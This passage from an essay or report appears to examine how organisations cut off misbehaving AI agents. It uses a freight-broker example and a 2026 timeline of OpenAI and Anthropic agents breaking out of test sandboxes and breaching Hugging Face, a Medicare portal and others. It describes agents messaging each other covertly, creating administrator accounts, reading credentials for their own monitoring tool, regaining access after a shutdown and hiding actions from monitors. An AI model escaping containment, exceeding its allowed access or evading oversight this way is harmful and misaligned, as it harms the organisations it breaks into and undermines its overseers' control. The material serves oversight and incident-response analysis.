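Separate custody helps only if people can use what they hold. The owner needs a bank login that works from a device the agents can't reach, and paper copies of the phone numbers for the bank, the vendor and the cloud company. The owner also needs authority to act before anyone knows what went wrong. A standing rule could be to suspend the payment agent after any unexplained payment above $10,000, then investigate. With such a rule, the broker relies less on the administrator's account of events.

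A manual route adds security risks, because a thief could steal its login and a caller with a convincing story might persuade an employee to use it. Someone also has to do the agents' work during the shutdown. If nobody on the staff can pay a carrier by hand, the owner may hesitate to use the switch even when it works.

Regular drills are the simplest way to find out. Once a quarter, two employees could cut off the payment agent without warning it, check that its payments stop, and pay the morning's invoices themselves. They might discover that nobody remembers a password, or that the only person with the bank login has left the company. At $50 an hour, a half-day drill for two people would cost $400, or $1,600 a year for all four. Suppose that practice cuts the time to stop an agent from seven days to one, and that the agent is paying $3,000 a day in forged invoices. The drills would then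 save $18,000 per incident, so they would be worth their cost if the broker expected such an incident more than about once in eleven years.

A drill tests the staff and the controls better than it tests the agent, because an agent that accepts a two-hour interruption might still resist a permanent one if it could tell the difference. The staff should therefore confirm that the payments have stopped by checking the bank's own records instead of asking the administrator.

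A freight broker can manage all this because its bank and cloud company built the controls. An AI company whose agents write the software that checks logins has a harder task. Its staff could have their own passwords and practise using them every month, but they would still depend on code that the agents wrote and that no person has fully read. The company would need at least one control that people can understand and operate without that code, such as a circuit breaker in a room with an ordinary lock.

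## What happened when access was withdrawn

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both found that their own agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests or training. These cases test whether an owner can stop an agent that is doing harm, unlike cases where a vendor cuts off a customer such as Cursor. Few owners are better placed to stop an agent, because both companies hold their models' weights and control the machines that run them. OpenAI usually began stopping its agents within hours of deciding to, but it took much longer to notice the harm or to decide that it called for a shutdown.

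### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran the agents in sandboxes, closed environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents got out on 8 July through a flaw in an internal service that supplied their software. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material that would help them pass their tests. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of its production systems, took credentials and copied private code. METR, which investigated independently, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

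Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to Dubach, a blogger who summarises the company's later report. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack that an autonomous AI agent system carried out from start to finish. The company did not know whose system it was, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that it had gone to the police.

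OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July, an alarm flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI. Staff investigating it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the two companies had been investigating the same incident.

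The victim was therefore the first to cut off the agents' access effectively, shutting them out of its own systems a week before OpenAI knew its agents were involved. This fits the account in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, whose sources said OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over.

### Warnings that did not lead to a shutdown

By 26 May, long before the attack, agents in training had reached the internet without permission and were leaving one another messages on the internal software service. One of OpenAI's teams noticed both at about that time.

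On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a security test and saw that the agents were using the software service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff saw no need to stop the test and advised accordingly.

The agents kept going until the service crashed on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that agents had given themselves administrator access. This time OpenAI took the service offline the same day, cancelled the agents' credentials, and brought up a rebuilt version on 6 July. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

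The fourth premise failed in May and June, when somebody at OpenAI knew enough to act but nobody stopped the agents. The second failed in July. OpenAI did withdraw some access then, but the agents found a replacement within a day of the restart because the rebuilt service had another weakness that nobody knew about.

Staff seem more likely to have made the June decision because they misjudged what they were looking at than because withdrawing access would have been expensive. Unlike the freight broker's agents, a test run earns nothing, and stopping one only causes some delay. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand at the time how much the messages between agents mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

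OpenAI now runs software that reads its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. The company claims that this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI is judging with hindsight. The team did have an alert in June.

### The hours after the alarm

Agents set off the alert on 19 July at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys. Some of these were for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool, so the agents had come close to controlling it.

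By the end of 20 July, OpenAI had blocked the test completely, closed 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages, and deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down the whole family of research models involved, but six days later it found one more saved version still running. Although OpenAI controlled every machine involved, ten days passed between the first alert and the last shutdown.

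Ending an agent's run also did not remove what the agent had left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material from the earlier break-in and used it to regain administrator access. A broker's booking agent could likewise pick up a password that the payment agent had saved.

OpenAI has since set a time limit for responding to top-priority alerts. Its 18 August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), says that staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. On 19 July, this rule would have stopped the tests at 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored passwords. By September, Fortune (2026) was describing the pause as automatic and reported that Anthropic said it had built a similar tool. An automatic pause is stronger because it doesn't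 depend on somebody being willing to stop the activity.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for the Hugging Face investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Neither figure includes staff time or delayed research.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time (18 June UTC), the agent hacked into the online statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved data that included non-public statistics. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

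Nobody stopped this agent. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, says that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. By then it was too late to prevent the incident, but OpenAI could still warn the people who ran the portal, and it waited another 29 days to do so.

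There were then delays on the Australian side too. OpenAI sent the warning at 2:42 am on 10 September to a public address for reporting security problems. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, saw it the following afternoon in a daily check of the inbox. Its staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline at six that evening. The prime minister's office heard four days later. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), the prime minister made the breaches public less than two weeks before a parliamentary hearing on 6 October.

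At that hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. Hugging Face's own defences had caught the agents within days, but Services Australia apparently noticed nothing in nearly three months, even though Kwon described the agent's methods as "not super-sophisticated".

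OpenAI's more recent record is better. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon told the hearing that the company now monitors models as they work during training, and that this had allowed it to warn the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours.

OpenAI says it spends more than $500,000 a day searching for old incidents, using its models to go through about 50 petabytes of records on some 7,000 accelerators. That is about $3 an hour per accelerator. At $500,000 a day, a month of searching would cost $15 million, as much as the highest estimate for the Hugging Face investigation.

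### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, some as early as April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. Mythos 5 had published a harmful piece of software that ran on 15 systems.

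The earliest of these breaches happened 91 to 120 days before the disclosure. Anthropic must have discovered it in between, so the delay could be due to slow detection, slow disclosure or both.

The UK AI Security Institute, an outside body, has found similar behaviour. It recorded 19 unauthorised actions by the two companies' models during security tests, including attempts to create false online identities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Mythos 5 took most of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the Australian hearing that the company had also searched hundreds of millions of records for breaches of Australian government websites and found none.

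### How long each step took

The table counts days from the first harmful act in each case. Medicare's dates are in Australian time. The last row covers an escape that led OpenAI to pause training in September.

| Case | Agents acted | Company learned of it | Access cut off | Public learned of it | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First internet access from OpenAI's training | 26 May | About the same day, in one team | Partly on 5 July (40 days); more fully on 20 July (55 days) | By 26 August (92 days) | Deciding to act |
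| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July (9 days) | By Hugging Face on 13 July (2 days); by OpenAI on 20 July (9 days) | 16 July (5 days); OpenAI's role on 21 July (10 days) | Noticing |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August (54 days) | By Services Australia on 15 September (88 days) | Late September (over 95 days) | Noticing, then warning the victim |
| Anthropic's tests | From April | By 30 July (up to 120 days) | Later pause, which Anthropic reported on 31 August | 30 July (up to 120 days) | Noticing or disclosing |
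| OpenAI's September escape | 20 September | Same day | Same day | 25 September (5 days) | Keeping the agent offline |

In the residual bound, m is the number of months a problem goes undetected. Counting 30 days to a month, m was 0.3 for Hugging Face, 1.8 for Medicare and at most 4 for Anthropic's earliest breach. The freight broker lost $120,000 because its booking agent's overpayments went unnoticed for four months. At the same monthly rate, it would have lost $9,000 with the delay in the Hugging Face case and $54,000 with the delay in the Medicare case.

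Faster detection would help less against a break-in than against steady overpayment. The agents did most of their damage at Hugging Face in about two days. The Medicare breach took about an hour, so an owner that noticed the next morning would have been too late to stop it. Sudden losses like these belong in K, not in m, and they count towards the owner's bound only if the victims sue or the owner pays to repair the damage.

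The real delays are probably longer than the table suggests, because it includes only incidents that somebody found. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations as a result of its review, which goes back to November 2025, and most of these cases are not public. If the review finds 80 percent of the affected organisations, another 25 still don't know for every 100 informed.

Most of the dates come from the companies. Hugging Face's account independently supports the dates of the July attack, and the Australian documents support the September dates. But only OpenAI can say when it first understood what its agents had done, and it has an obvious interest in the answer.

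### Pausing the training

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also withdrew computing power from models that had not been caught doing anything wrong. It immediately paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reach the internet, and restarted them one at a time. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. This method trains models by rewarding successful attempts at a task. OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold when it announced the pause on 18 August. According to its later post *Path to Astra* (2026), the run restarted on 28 August.

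Anthropic at first took a different position, saying in mid-August that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). At the end of the month, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said it had halted security tests with outside access and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The two statements may be compatible, since the pause covered only part of Anthropic's training.

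OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after it stopped, which puts the start of the pause on 20 September. OpenAI did not announce the resumption until 23 October.

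News reports disagree about the reason for the September pause. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, a Norwegian report, links it to incidents during the summer in which agents overstepped their instructions on US government websites. OpenAI disclosed those incidents on 25 September, a few hours before it announced the pause. If the pause began five days before the announcement, the escape better explains why it started, though the summer incidents may have made OpenAI more cautious about ending it.

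Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of the new environments. They succeeded in several ways, using previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. It also says it found no easy route to the internet that agents could use without its monitors detecting it.

Outside reviewers give some reason for doubt. METR and the research group Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a trial review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says that agents could have used one of these weaknesses to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness that affected its product safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes.

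The pauses are good evidence that a company will sometimes give up valuable work to stop its agents. OpenAI did so twice in three months, while competing with Anthropic and preparing to sell shares to the public. The pauses are weaker evidence of what it would do without outside scrutiny. Hugging Face had published its account of the attack and told the police before OpenAI stopped anything in July. In September OpenAI acted before the public knew, but by then journalists and several governments were watching it closely.

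### What a freight broker could do

A company that rents its model could not have taken most of these steps. The freight broker can't lock away a model's weights, search billions of past runs or halt training. If the fault is in the model, the broker has to wait for the vendor to find and report it.

The broker's own part of the job is much easier, though, because it has only four agents and its bank can tell it exactly who has access to the account. OpenAI had to trace hundreds of agents through systems where they had created accounts for themselves. The broker's agents would also normally run with the safeguards that OpenAI had turned off for its tests. OpenAI says that in a later experiment, running its models with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce their tendency to break into the surrounding systems more than a hundredfold. That result comes from OpenAI and concerns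 break-ins, so it is weak evidence of whether a booking agent would overpay for trucks.

Someone would still need to tell the broker about a problem, and the broker would need to read the message in time. OpenAI's warning sat for more than 35 hours in an Australian government inbox that staff checked once a day.
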